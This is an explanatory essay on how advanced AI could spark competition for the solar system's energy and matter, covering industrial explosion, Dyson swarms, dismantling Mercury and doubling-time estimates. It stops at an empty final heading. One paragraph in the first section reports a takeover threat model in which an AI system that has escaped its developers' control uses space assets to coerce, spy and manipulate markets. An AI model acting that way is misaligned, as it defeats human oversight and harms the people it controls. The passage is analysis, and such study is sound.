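# Competition for the Solar System's Energy and Matter After Advanced AI

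## What the contest is and why advanced AI might start it

Space resources are the matter, energy and useful locations beyond Earth: metals in asteroids, ice near the Moon's poles, well-placed orbits and, above all, sunlight. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches Earth, and nobody owns the rest, or the asteroids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies, though lawyers disagree about how far that stops a company from mining one. Who gets these resources has mattered little so far, because people have had to build nearly all space machinery on Earth and launch it on rockets.

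Advanced AI could lead to large-scale competition for the solar system's energy and matter. If AI systems learn to do the work of engineers, and robots the work of factory workers, a state or company could send machinery into space that builds more machinery from the materials it finds there. If only one actor had that ability, there would be no contest. The harder case to judge is one in which several actors can automate industry at around the same time and most of the energy and matter within their reach has no owner.

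People have written about industry in space for decades, but the worry that AI could set off a scramble for space resources is fairly new. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists races for offworld resources, along with AI takeover and new bioweapons, as "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life.

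### The basic terms

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. For instance, a team of AI agents might find a more efficient way to train models, and the resulting models might find the next improvement in half the time. This loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the odds of that are roughly even.

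An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories with little human labour. Picture a robot factory whose output goes into two more robot factories, which then do the same. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains why nothing like this has happened before. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories are no use without workers to staff them. Nobody can manufacture workers. Once robots can fill the jobs, it pays to plough most output back into more capacity, and growth compounds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

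*Self-replicating industry* is machinery that can make most of the parts for copies of itself from local material and energy. A lunar plant would qualify if it smelted lunar soil into metal and silicon, turned those into solar panels and robot bodies, and imported only its computer chips. The definition requires only most of the parts because a plant that needs a small shipment from Earth for each copy can still grow quickly, as long as the shipments continue.

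A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 to help astronomers search for other civilisations. He suggested that a civilisation that had outgrown its planet might surround its star with structures to catch the light, and that astronomers could detect the structures' waste heat in the infrared. Dyson had in mind a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, not the solid shell of popular accounts, which would be mechanically impossible. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a Dyson swarm as solar panels in orbit around the Sun, which need not encircle it. A partial swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

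A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses. A country whose automated factories built more armed drones each month than the rest of the world had would probably have such an advantage, even if it never used them. The weaker *first-mover advantage* is a lasting gain from starting before rivals. Much of the disagreement over space is about whether a first-mover advantage could grow into a decisive one.

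### Who might compete

States are the obvious contestants, and writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind. Automation could add others, because an autonomous industrial base does not need a large population. Binder notes that a small state with such a base could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one. A mid-sized country with raw materials and access to good AI models might matter more in this contest than it does now.

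Private companies already play a large part in space. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, puts the global space economy above $600 billion and the number of private space startups in the tens of thousands. Its main point is that the leading firms are no longer merely contractors that carry out missions for a government. This makes it hard to draw a line between state and company. The US government relies on SpaceX's rockets, which account for much of American strength in launch, but SpaceX needs licences from the government. If a company in that position built the first large solar array around the Sun, it is not obvious whether the company or the government would control it.

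Either kind of contestant would act through AI systems. An AI agent that faithfully picks the next asteroid to mine adds no new interests to the contest, but it does speed it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the change in pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human institutions would have to oversee a scramble for asteroids at roughly that speed, or leave it to AI systems.

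AI systems might also compete on their own behalf, if they had their own goals and their developers lost control of them. *AI takeover using space assets*, another essay on the same forum, concludes that space assets alone probably could not enable a lasting takeover of the world. They could still help a superintelligent system to disrupt, coerce, spy and manipulate markets. Many of these assets are also vulnerable, because many operators run old hardware or off-the-shelf components with poor security, and many military systems depend on commercial ones. An AI system that had somehow acquired self-replicating industry off Earth would be a more serious contestant. The same considerations would then apply to it as to a state or a company, with the large difference that elections, lawsuits and retirement would not limit its power.

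### Why a peaceful land grab could be decisive

The case that MacAskill and Moorhouse make has three steps, and a reader can get off at any of them.

The contest begins with a speed-up in research. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times more efficient to run each year and the stock of chips to run them on grows about two and a half times. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but total effort rises sharply once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers. By the paper's model, a 600-fold rise over a decade would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into those ten years. In its cautious scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and no software feedback loop appears,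 the rise is about ten-million-fold. The obvious objection is that research also needs laboratories, materials and experiments that take time. The paper accepts this and still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because so much extra thinking could go into choosing better experiments.

The next step in the argument is that better robots set off an industrial explosion, which energy supply would not soon limit. Humanity uses energy equivalent to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so capturing the light on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would allow a hundredfold increase in energy use. The supply beyond Earth is around a billion times larger.

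Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a country or company that took offworld resources first could turn a temporary lead into lasting power. Russia did this on a far smaller scale. It grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times the size by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and the territory still makes the Russian state powerful long after that advantage disappeared. The first to take offworld resources could come to dominate everyone else without fighting, and even without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls this "permanent material superiority". Forethought also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, so the two sources are not independent.

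The Russian case fits only in part. It shows that an asset can outlast the lead that won it, but Russia took inhabited land by force, and the offworld version is supposed to need neither conquest nor victims. The absence of victims arguably makes matters worse for rivals, because countries tend to respond to an invasion or a plain breach of a treaty and have less practice in responding to a firm that keeps adding solar panels to an empty orbit. According to Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), whoever first builds self-replicating industry beyond Earth might gain a lasting decisive advantage without violence and without "(arguably)" violating international law. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that if the law were clear, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

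Binder gives reasons to doubt that every country would hold back, at least from automating industry on Earth. If one country gave up the robots and a rival did not, the rival would acquire a vastly larger industrial base. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the same machines, and the temptation would never fade. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, so a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A government that even partly believed this would find it hard to justify holding back to its own citizens.

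### When space would begin to matter

Forethought, the group that has pressed the argument hardest, is unsure how urgent it is. In its 2026 list of projects, it proposes an institute for space governance but says it is much less confident about this idea than about the others, because space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion. It was running a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars in the hope of finding out.

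The arithmetic supports the caveat, since a hundredfold increase in energy use takes fewer than seven doublings, all of which could happen on Earth. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* objects that Earth has so much room for growth that whoever grows fastest might gain a decisive advantage before anyone needs to leave. The essay's author replies that an actor trailing on Earth could overtake the leader by starting on a Dyson swarm earlier or investing far more in it. Both could be right, depending on how evenly matched the rivals are. Expansion into space would only extend the lead of an actor that had already won on Earth, but it would reopen the contest if nobody had.

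Heat limits growth on Earth, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. That output is only about twelve doublings above present energy use. An industrial explosion that kept going would have to move off Earth before then, so the caveat mostly affects when space matters. It casts doubt on whether space matters at all only if growth stops early or one actor has already won control on Earth.

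Others doubt the whole timetable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asks, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* In late 2025, the question's 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3%. That is a small group, and five years is a short window, since by Binder's account the economy would need several years after AGI to double its total production once. Still, the forecast is a reason not to assume that a swarm would automatically follow AGI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but have rarely worked out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build.

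By the second half of 2026, AI had advanced much further in intellectual work than in physical production. In August, Binder reported that AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, and that researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That figure was doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. The industrial explosion therefore has a long way to go, even if the intelligence explosion comes soon.

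The other fact is that SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. The researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why in a conversation Forethought released on 10 November 2026. The United States is unlikely to keep that share forever. If AI can automate industry while it does, the country will enter the contest with nearly all the world's launch capacity. Several countries may have cheap rockets of their own if AI takes another twenty years. Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead on Earth, and why the prospect of such a lead could shape a bargain between the two countries even if no space race took place. Because governments negotiate over what they expect to happen, the contest can have effects well before anyone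 mines an asteroid.

### The judgements to make, in order

The first question in judging how seriously to take this contest is how much energy and matter a contestant could actually claim and use. The second is how quickly they could do it, because a swarm of solar collectors that took centuries to build would give everyone time to react. The third is which resources are scarce. Sunlight may be plentiful while good orbits or a particular chemical element are not, and rivals would compete for those first. These questions need answers before it makes sense to ask what a head start is worth and whether a leader could exclude the others by occupying the best sites or destroying their launches.

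If exclusion looks possible, it matters what the law lets a claimant take today and what would count as a breach that others could act on. It also matters whether rivals bargain or fight. They may all prefer some division to a war and still fail to agree on it if one of them will soon be strong enough to break the agreement. Almost all resources lie outside the solar system, and a race for other star systems might come later, be less fierce, or be the contest that needs settling first. The remaining problems are choosing a division that the parties could accept and enforcing it on states and companies whose industries may double in size between one review conference and the next.

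## Counting the energy and matter that can be claimed

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (a watt is one joule of energy per second). Humanity uses about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 billion billion joules. The Sun's output is therefore about 20 trillion times human use, and the sunlight reaching Earth is about 9,000 times human use.

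To catch more of the Sun's light, a contestant needs matter to build collectors. The last two columns of the table show how much mass each body would supply per square metre if all of it were made into collectors covering a full sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. That sphere has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.

| Resource | Amount | Per m² of a full sphere | Per m² of 0.1% of the sphere |
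|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | – | – |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | – | – |
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | – | – |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1.2 kg | 1,200 kg |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 260 g | 260 kg |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 8.5 g | 8.5 kg |
| Near-Earth asteroids | about 1 × 10¹⁷ kg | 0.0004 g | 0.4 g |

Astronomers know the asteroid belt's mass well because its gravity slightly alters the motions of the planets. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) derives it from some 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft, with an error below 1%. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, is about 50 times as massive, but sunlight there is roughly a thousand times weaker than at Earth.

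The total mass of near-Earth asteroids is less certain. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history of the Earth* (Fernández, 2025) estimates 1.67 × 10¹⁶ kg for those less than 10 km across. Only four larger ones are known, and their diameters and likely densities imply another 8 × 10¹⁶ kg. One of them, Ganymed, is 38 km wide and makes up about 70% of the total near-Earth mass. In the asteroid belt, Ceres, Vesta and Pallas hold about 60% of the mass. An agreement that divided asteroids by number could therefore leave one party with most of the material.

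### Why heat pushes industry off Earth

Carl Shulman, who studies the transition to an economy run by AI, suggests in a podcast interview with Wiblin that people might harvest 5–10% of the sunlight reaching Earth to power industry. That would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 computers that each matched a human brain in computing power and energy efficiency. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as Earth does.

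The capacity to shed heat matters because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add fairly little heat, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the surface anyway. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release extra heat, which Earth can shed only by getting warmer.

Human energy use now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with about 240 watts of absorbed sunlight. A hundredfold increase from non-solar sources would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousandfold increase would warm the surface by around 10°C, not counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour.

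*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the term "Kelvin Limit" for the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100°C. If the greenhouse effect stayed as it is now, that would happen at around 12,000 times present energy use, or between 13 and 14 doublings. The paper treats this as a limit that efficiency cannot raise. More efficient machines could do far more with each joule before anyone reached the limit, but each joule would still produce the same heat.

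How soon waste heat matters depends on how fast energy use grows. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. If energy use kept pace with Binder's automated economy and doubled every year, it would rise a thousandfold in ten years.

Switching entirely to solar power on Earth would mostly avoid the heat problem, but the supply of sunlight is limited. Perfect panels over the whole planet would allow only about 13 doublings, and Shulman's 10% would allow fewer than ten. Collectors in space can radiate their waste heat away directly, so a swarm of them can keep growing long after industry on Earth has had to stop growing.

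### How much collector each body could supply

People have barely started collecting the Sun's energy in space. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), they had put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit by the time it was written, less than a billionth of a billionth of the area of a full sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance. The same paper calculates that a shell one centimetre thick at that distance would take about an Earth's worth of material. Separate collectors could be much thinner.

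A solar collector can be only so thin, because sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) puts the minimum for a simple collector at about 0.8 grams per square metre. Below that, the push exceeds the Sun's gravity and the collector blows away. Changing its distance from the Sun does not help, because both forces weaken with distance at the same rate.

The asteroid belt could supply 8.5 grams per square metre for a full sphere at Earth's distance, about ten times the minimum. That is equivalent to a layer of aluminium 3 thousandths of a millimetre thick, about a fifth the thickness of kitchen foil. Such a layer might work as a mirror, but a collector also needs wiring, steering and a way to transmit its power. If the swarm covered only 0.1% of the sphere, the belt could supply 8.5 kg per square metre, slightly less than the weight of an ordinary rooftop panel. A partial swarm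 of that size therefore looks feasible with fairly heavy, simple collectors, while a full one would need extremely light ones. Both figures are generous because they assume that every kilogram is usable, and asteroids contain a good deal of material that a panel does not need.

The near-Earth asteroids could not supply even 0.1% of the sphere, because spreading their matter over that area would provide only 0.4 grams per square metre, which is below the minimum. At 1 kg per square metre, they would still yield collectors that caught about 800 times the sunlight reaching Earth, so a contestant could far outgrow any possible economy on Earth without touching the main belt. The Moon has much more matter, and 1% of it would provide 2.6 kg per square metre for a swarm covering 0.1% of the sphere.

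Mercury alone has enough matter for a full swarm of reasonably solid collectors. Spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, it would supply 1.2 kg per square metre. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 times Earth's, according to Las Cumbres Observatory. A sphere at that distance would catch just as much light with only 15% of the area, so the same matter would supply 7.8 kg per square metre.

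The drawback of building closer to the Sun is heat. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's, and a dark flat plate facing the Sun there would settle at around 260°C even if it radiated heat from both sides. Ordinary silicon cells lose nearly all their output at that temperature. A swarm that close would need different cells, or mirrors that focused the light onto engines built to run hot.

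### The energy needed to take Mercury apart

Mercury's gravity holds it together, so a miner needs energy to lift each piece away. For a sphere of uniform density, the total is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. With the mass and diameter from the European Space Agency fact sheet *Meet Mercury*, this comes to 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The true figure is somewhat higher because Mercury has a dense iron core, and real machinery would also waste some energy.

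Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes. But Mercury is small, and only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight falls on it, about the same as on Earth. If miners covered the whole planet in perfect solar panels and used all the energy for lifting, the job would take more than 300,000 years.

Anyone mining Mercury could finish in a reasonable time only by using the first material they lifted to collect more power. Launching a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes at least 9 million joules. If that kilogram became one square metre of collector that turned 20% of the sunlight at Mercury's distance into electricity, it would produce about 1,800 watts and generate the launch energy in under an hour and a half. Refining would take more energy than launching, since smelting a kilogram of aluminium on Earth takes around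 50 million joules, but the collector could generate enough for both in less than ten hours.

The new power has to get back to the mines, and the factories have to use it to build more mines and collectors. If both happen, each batch of collectors supplies the energy to build a larger one, and energy soon stops being the main constraint. The swarm's growth rate then depends mostly on how long machines take to build more machines.

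Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, calls the initial shortage of power a "bootstrap problem" and expects construction to take much longer than 1,000 years. But that estimate is for Jupiter, the planet in Dyson's original calculation, which would take 800 years of the Sun's entire output to dismantle and rearrange. The energy needed rises with the square of a planet's mass. Jupiter is about 6,000 times as massive as Mercury, and taking it apart would take over five million times as much energy. Carrigan's timescale is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to build a swarm from Mercury.

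Asteroids are much easier to take apart. Even Ceres, the largest in the belt, would need only about 80,000 joules per kilogram, against an average of 5.4 million for Mercury. But sunlight in the belt is about a seventh as strong as at Earth, so a miner there would have to accept less power from each collector or spend energy moving material inward.

### Checking a published figure for a small swarm

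According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, even 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but the obvious ways of calculating this ratio do not produce that figure. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is 20 billion times human energy use and about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Two sets of assumptions would produce the published figure of 700 million. In one, "Earth" means human energy use, and the swarm would have to deliver only about 3.5% of the light it catches as useful power. For example, the collectors might convert a third of the light to electricity, with nine-tenths of that electricity lost or used for other tasks. The 700 million would then be a cautious estimate.

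If "Earth" means the sunlight reaching the planet, the figure fits a full swarm that converts a third of the light. Then the 0.1% does not belong there, and the claim is about a thousand times too high. The first reading is closer to the essay's wording, but both fit the figure well enough that the arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which is meant.

The essay's strategic point holds either way. A 0.1% swarm with 20% efficient panels would deliver about four billion times the energy humanity uses now. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should specify the panel efficiency and what "Earth" refers to, which alone changes the ratio by a factor of 9,000.

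### Matter from the Sun itself

*Black Holes* (2011) puts 99.8% of the solar system's mass in the Sun, leaving at most 0.2% for all the planets, moons and asteroids, and concludes that any civilisation planning for the long term would want to use the Sun's mass. The proposed method is *star lifting*, heating or accelerating gas at the Sun's surface until it escapes. The gas would supply hydrogen for fusion and, in small proportions, the heavier elements that machines need.

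*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. It argues that the most computation a machine could perform depends on its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. If several actors were competing, each would want more machines than its rivals. A single coordinated civilisation might be more careful about irreversible steps, but the essay predicts that it would go ahead too, because it could convert the machines into something else later.

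Many astronomers, and probably most, think that engineering a star is impossible, according to *Starry Messages* (2010). Lifting a kilogram off the Sun takes about 190 billion joules, some 20,000 times as much as launching it from Mercury. Removing half the Sun would take its entire energy output for roughly 15 million years. Doing it in 10,000 years would take well over a thousand times the power of a full Dyson swarm. The extra power would have to come from another source, most plausibly from fusing some of the lifted hydrogen, which would release thousands of times the energy used to lift it. The energy required therefore does not rule out the essay's prediction.

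Others have studied star lifting as a way to preserve the Sun. Removing mass lowers the pressure in the core and slows fusion, so the star lasts longer. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) modelled how much mass various stars would have to lose as they aged to keep either their brightness or the light reaching a planet steady. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) uses their rate for the Sun, 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year. Removing mass at that rate would take about 1% of the Sun's output, and the collectors would have 0.7% of Mercury's mass, which is nearly as much as the asteroid belt.

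Even with a swarm that size, lifting one Mercury's worth of gas from the Sun would take about 6,600 years, and almost all of it would be hydrogen and helium. Planets and asteroids are far better sources of building material until contestants have used most of them. Their interests might then diverge in a new way, because star lifting dims the Sun, and a contestant who took its matter would reduce the power available to everyone who relied on its light.

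## Estimating how fast a Dyson swarm could be built

A swarm grows by doubling if its early collectors power the construction of later ones. Construction time depends on the starting mass of machinery, the mass of the finished swarm and the doubling time. Suppose a contestant starts with a million tonnes of self-replicating industry in space, which would take 10,000 rocket launches at 100 tonnes each. Turning about one Mercury mass into collectors would mean growing from 10⁹ to roughly 10²³ kilograms, which takes 46 to 47 doublings.

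| Start and goal | Doublings | Five-year doubling time | One-year doubling time | One-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million tonnes to a 0.1% swarm (10²⁰ kg) | 36.5 | 183 years | 37 years | 3.0 years |
| A million tonnes to a full swarm (10²³ kg) | 46.5 | 233 years | 47 years | 3.9 years |
| A thousand tonnes to a full swarm (10²³ kg) | 56.5 | 282 years | 56 years | 4.7 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the amount of starting machinery or the size of the finished swarm. Starting with a thousandth of the machinery adds only about ten doublings, and building a swarm a thousandth the size removes only about ten. The hard part is therefore estimating how fast industry in space could double, and whether it could keep up that pace until the swarm is finished.

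### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known schedule, for a swarm that would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet). Factories in space turn the material into "solar captors", thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The captors beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining.

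Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight the captors catch reaches Mercury as usable energy, and that a tenth of that energy launches material while the rest is used for refining or lost. They also assume that half of the planet's material is suitable for captors, and that processing it into captors and placing them in orbit takes five years. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong says that nothing happens for five years, then power jumps when the first generation of captors comes online, and jumps again with the second.

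On these assumptions, a square metre of captor at Mercury's distance from the Sun supplies about 300 watts for launching, enough to lift 5,300 kilograms in five years. Half of that material is usable, and a square metre of captor needs about 3.9 kilograms, so in each five-year leap a square metre yields almost 700 more. Six such leaps would turn one square kilometre into a full swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, Mercury is fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and the last captors would start work about five years later.

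Going from one square kilometre to a full swarm in 36 years takes 55 doublings, an average of one every eight months. This doubling time is easy to confuse with the five-year construction time, as happened in the author's replies to readers of the essay on three stages of competition. If the captors doubled only every five years, the swarm would take about 275 years. Most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years because that is enough time for six doublings, which account for about 98% of the total.

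Binder's 2026 series on automated industry includes a simple model of such delays, in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. If industry would grow at rate r with no delay, and each new machine takes time L to start working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL).

For Armstrong and Sandberg's captors, r is about 135 a year, because each square metre supplies the material for 135 more in a year. With a five-year delay, the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. Speeding up the factories to cut the delay to one year would shorten the doubling time to just over two months, whereas making the captors twice as productive would shorten it only to seven and a half.

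The model leaves around 80 million joules for refining each kilogram launched, which is more than smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes. Its weakness is that it counts only the captors and assumes that mines, mass drivers and factories will keep up with the power supply. Those must be built too, and a factory is harder to copy than a mirror. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the details hardly matter, because any working feedback loop would complete the swarm in a few cycles. This is a good argument that the swarm would not take thousands of years, but much weaker support for the specific estimate of 31 years.

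### A slower plan and a faster one

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) proposes making 5.5 billion satellites in factories on Mars and launching them into orbit around the planet with electromagnetic accelerators. Smith thinks construction could begin by 2040 and that within 50 years the swarm could supply as much power as humanity used in 2019.

Sunlight at Mars is 23 times weaker than at Mercury, so each satellite has to be much bigger to collect the same energy. Smith accepts this because Mars is easier to reach and its milder temperatures allow simpler designs. A spacecraft can reach Mars in seven months, while the BepiColombo mission's planned route to Mercury took seven years. These are good reasons to choose Mars if people have to ship a lot of machinery from Earth, but they matter less if the first shipment can copy itself.

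Smith's target is about 20 billion times smaller than a 0.1% swarm. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the captors would exceed this target after roughly 11 years. Smith's abstract also gives the swarm an efficiency of 0.74–2.77% of the Sun's output. These percentages make more sense as the share of the light hitting the satellites that becomes useful power. They cannot be the share of the Sun's output that the swarm captures, because Smith's target is a tiny fraction of 1% of that output.

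The essay on three stages of competition estimates that building a full swarm from asteroids instead of Mercury would take between 20 and 60 years. Its author said the range came mostly from an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, with refining costs added, and should be treated as a subjective opinion. The author also guessed that turning asteroid material into a captor might take days or weeks after AGI. At that speed, the delay equation would give a swarm in much less than 20 years unless something else slowed construction. The author suggested that the limit could be a rare material, such as one needed for onboard computers, or argon for ion thrusters.

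One reader replied that the whole range was too slow, because a colony of 10⁹ kilograms that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. The arithmetic is right, as the table shows, but the reader acknowledged that it ignores heat. It also assumes that industry could double every month, and most of the work on whether that is possible concerns Earth.

### How fast automated industry could double

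*The AI industrial explosion part 1* explains where Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year comes from. US government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder adds the machinery each industry needs and how fast it wears out, replaces the workers with robots and computers, and calculates the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests everything. Worse ores slow this growth only slightly. Consumption slows it more. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so the 46.5 doublings would take 78 years.

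The estimate assumes that robots use today's methods, which companies chose because workers are expensive and capital is cheap. *Part 3* of the series drops that assumption. Robots do not need offices or driver's cabs, and building a machine to last 30 years wastes metal in an economy that doubles every year. Some older production methods become attractive again because they used more workers and less machinery. These changes lower Binder's central estimate to between four and eight months without any new technology. One reader of the series estimated about five weeks by assuming machines five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale.

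Energy production might double faster still. A reader of *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself before its panels have produced the energy needed to make the copy. The objection is serious with today's equipment, because a solar farm takes about a year to produce that much energy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder describes a stripped-down system that would last only one year but produce the energy needed to copy it in about ten days. After accounting for delays and the energy the factories require, Binder finds that solar power could double in ten days to a month. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder is less sure how fast their production could grow.

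Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up. They think the number of robots would likely double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If industry in space began with a one-year doubling time, which then shortened at that pace until it reached one month, it would grow from a million tonnes to a full swarm in 5 to 12 years.

In January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill went further, discussing the case for weekly doublings in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe an industrial explosion in three phases, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then run machines that copy themselves, and finally use machines that build with atomic precision. They also consider limits from natural resources. Weekly doublings would finish a full swarm in under a year, but nobody has shown how to build the machines needed for the last phase.

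All of these figures are better evidence about Earth than about space, because American factories cool their equipment with air and water and usually get missing parts by lorry. Binder also calculates how fast an automated economy could grow, rather than forecasting how fast it will. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

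### What would slow construction in space

Heat is probably the most serious problem for a full swarm made from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that miners might struggle to cool the planet's core, but the launchers would also produce heat. Lifting nearly all of Mercury in four years would take an average of about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If 1% of that turned into heat on the ground, the surface would reach more than 2,000°C, and iron and rock would melt. Keeping the surface near 700°C with the same losses would make the job take about 135 years, no matter how fast the machines could copy themselves.

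More efficient launchers or large radiators raised off the ground would help. The limit barely affects a small swarm. At 700°C and with 1% losses, miners could lift a thousandth of Mercury in less than three months if they refined the material in space.

Asteroids have much more surface area for their mass, so they shed heat more easily, but they are far apart. The lowest-energy route from the middle of the asteroid belt to Earth's distance from the Sun takes about 15 months. By the delay equation, an industry that could otherwise double every month would double only every six months if all its material had to make that trip. Factories that stayed in the belt would avoid the delay but receive weaker sunlight.

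Scarce elements would affect the design of the collectors more than the swarm's completion date. *Part 4* finds that Binder's fast-growing solar panels would use up Earth's known reserves of caesium and iodine once they reached around 100 trillion watts, about five times human energy use. A swarm that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output with 20% efficient collectors would produce nearly a billion times that much power. It would have to be made from common materials, which is one advantage of Armstrong and Sandberg's iron mirrors and heat engines.

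The need for parts from Earth could stop growth much earlier. A lunar or asteroid plant can import its chips for the first few doublings, but a 0.1% swarm weighs about 10²⁰ kilograms. Shipping even a millionth of that from Earth would take a billion rocket launches carrying 100 tonnes each. Some readers of Binder's series suspected that chips would be the main bottleneck even on Earth. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of an economy's machinery, but had not yet studied the question in detail. Off Earth, the contestant would have to build a chip industry from nothing.

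Human labour raises a similar problem. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a lot of growth for an economy on Earth, but in space it covers just over four of the 46.5 doublings, so a large swarm requires almost complete automation.

Radiation and heat damage would wear out electronics, particularly near Mercury. This matters a great deal if growth is slow. An industry that added 15% to its collectors each year would double in five years if none failed, but it would shrink if a fifth of them failed each year. The same failure rate would hardly affect an industry that doubled every month.

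A nearly complete swarm would also be crowded. In Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), the astronomer Brian Lacki explains that collectors need to orbit at many different angles to catch light going in every direction. Collectors whose paths cross can meet at speeds comparable to their orbital speed, about 48 kilometres a second at Mercury's distance. Only a limited number of belts fit without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to avoid one another with small course corrections. A 0.1% swarm could probably keep to a few well-separated belts, so this problem, like the heat on Mercury, mainly affects the last ten doublings.

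The schedule for a 0.1% swarm is therefore easier to defend than one for a full swarm. If a million tonnes of industry in space doubled every eight to twelve months, near the slower end of Binder's estimates, it would produce a 0.1% swarm in about 24 to 37 years. Doubling every month would cut that to three years, but only if the machines could make their own chips and nearly everything else they need. Taking Mercury apart completely could take another century because of the heat.

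### When construction could start

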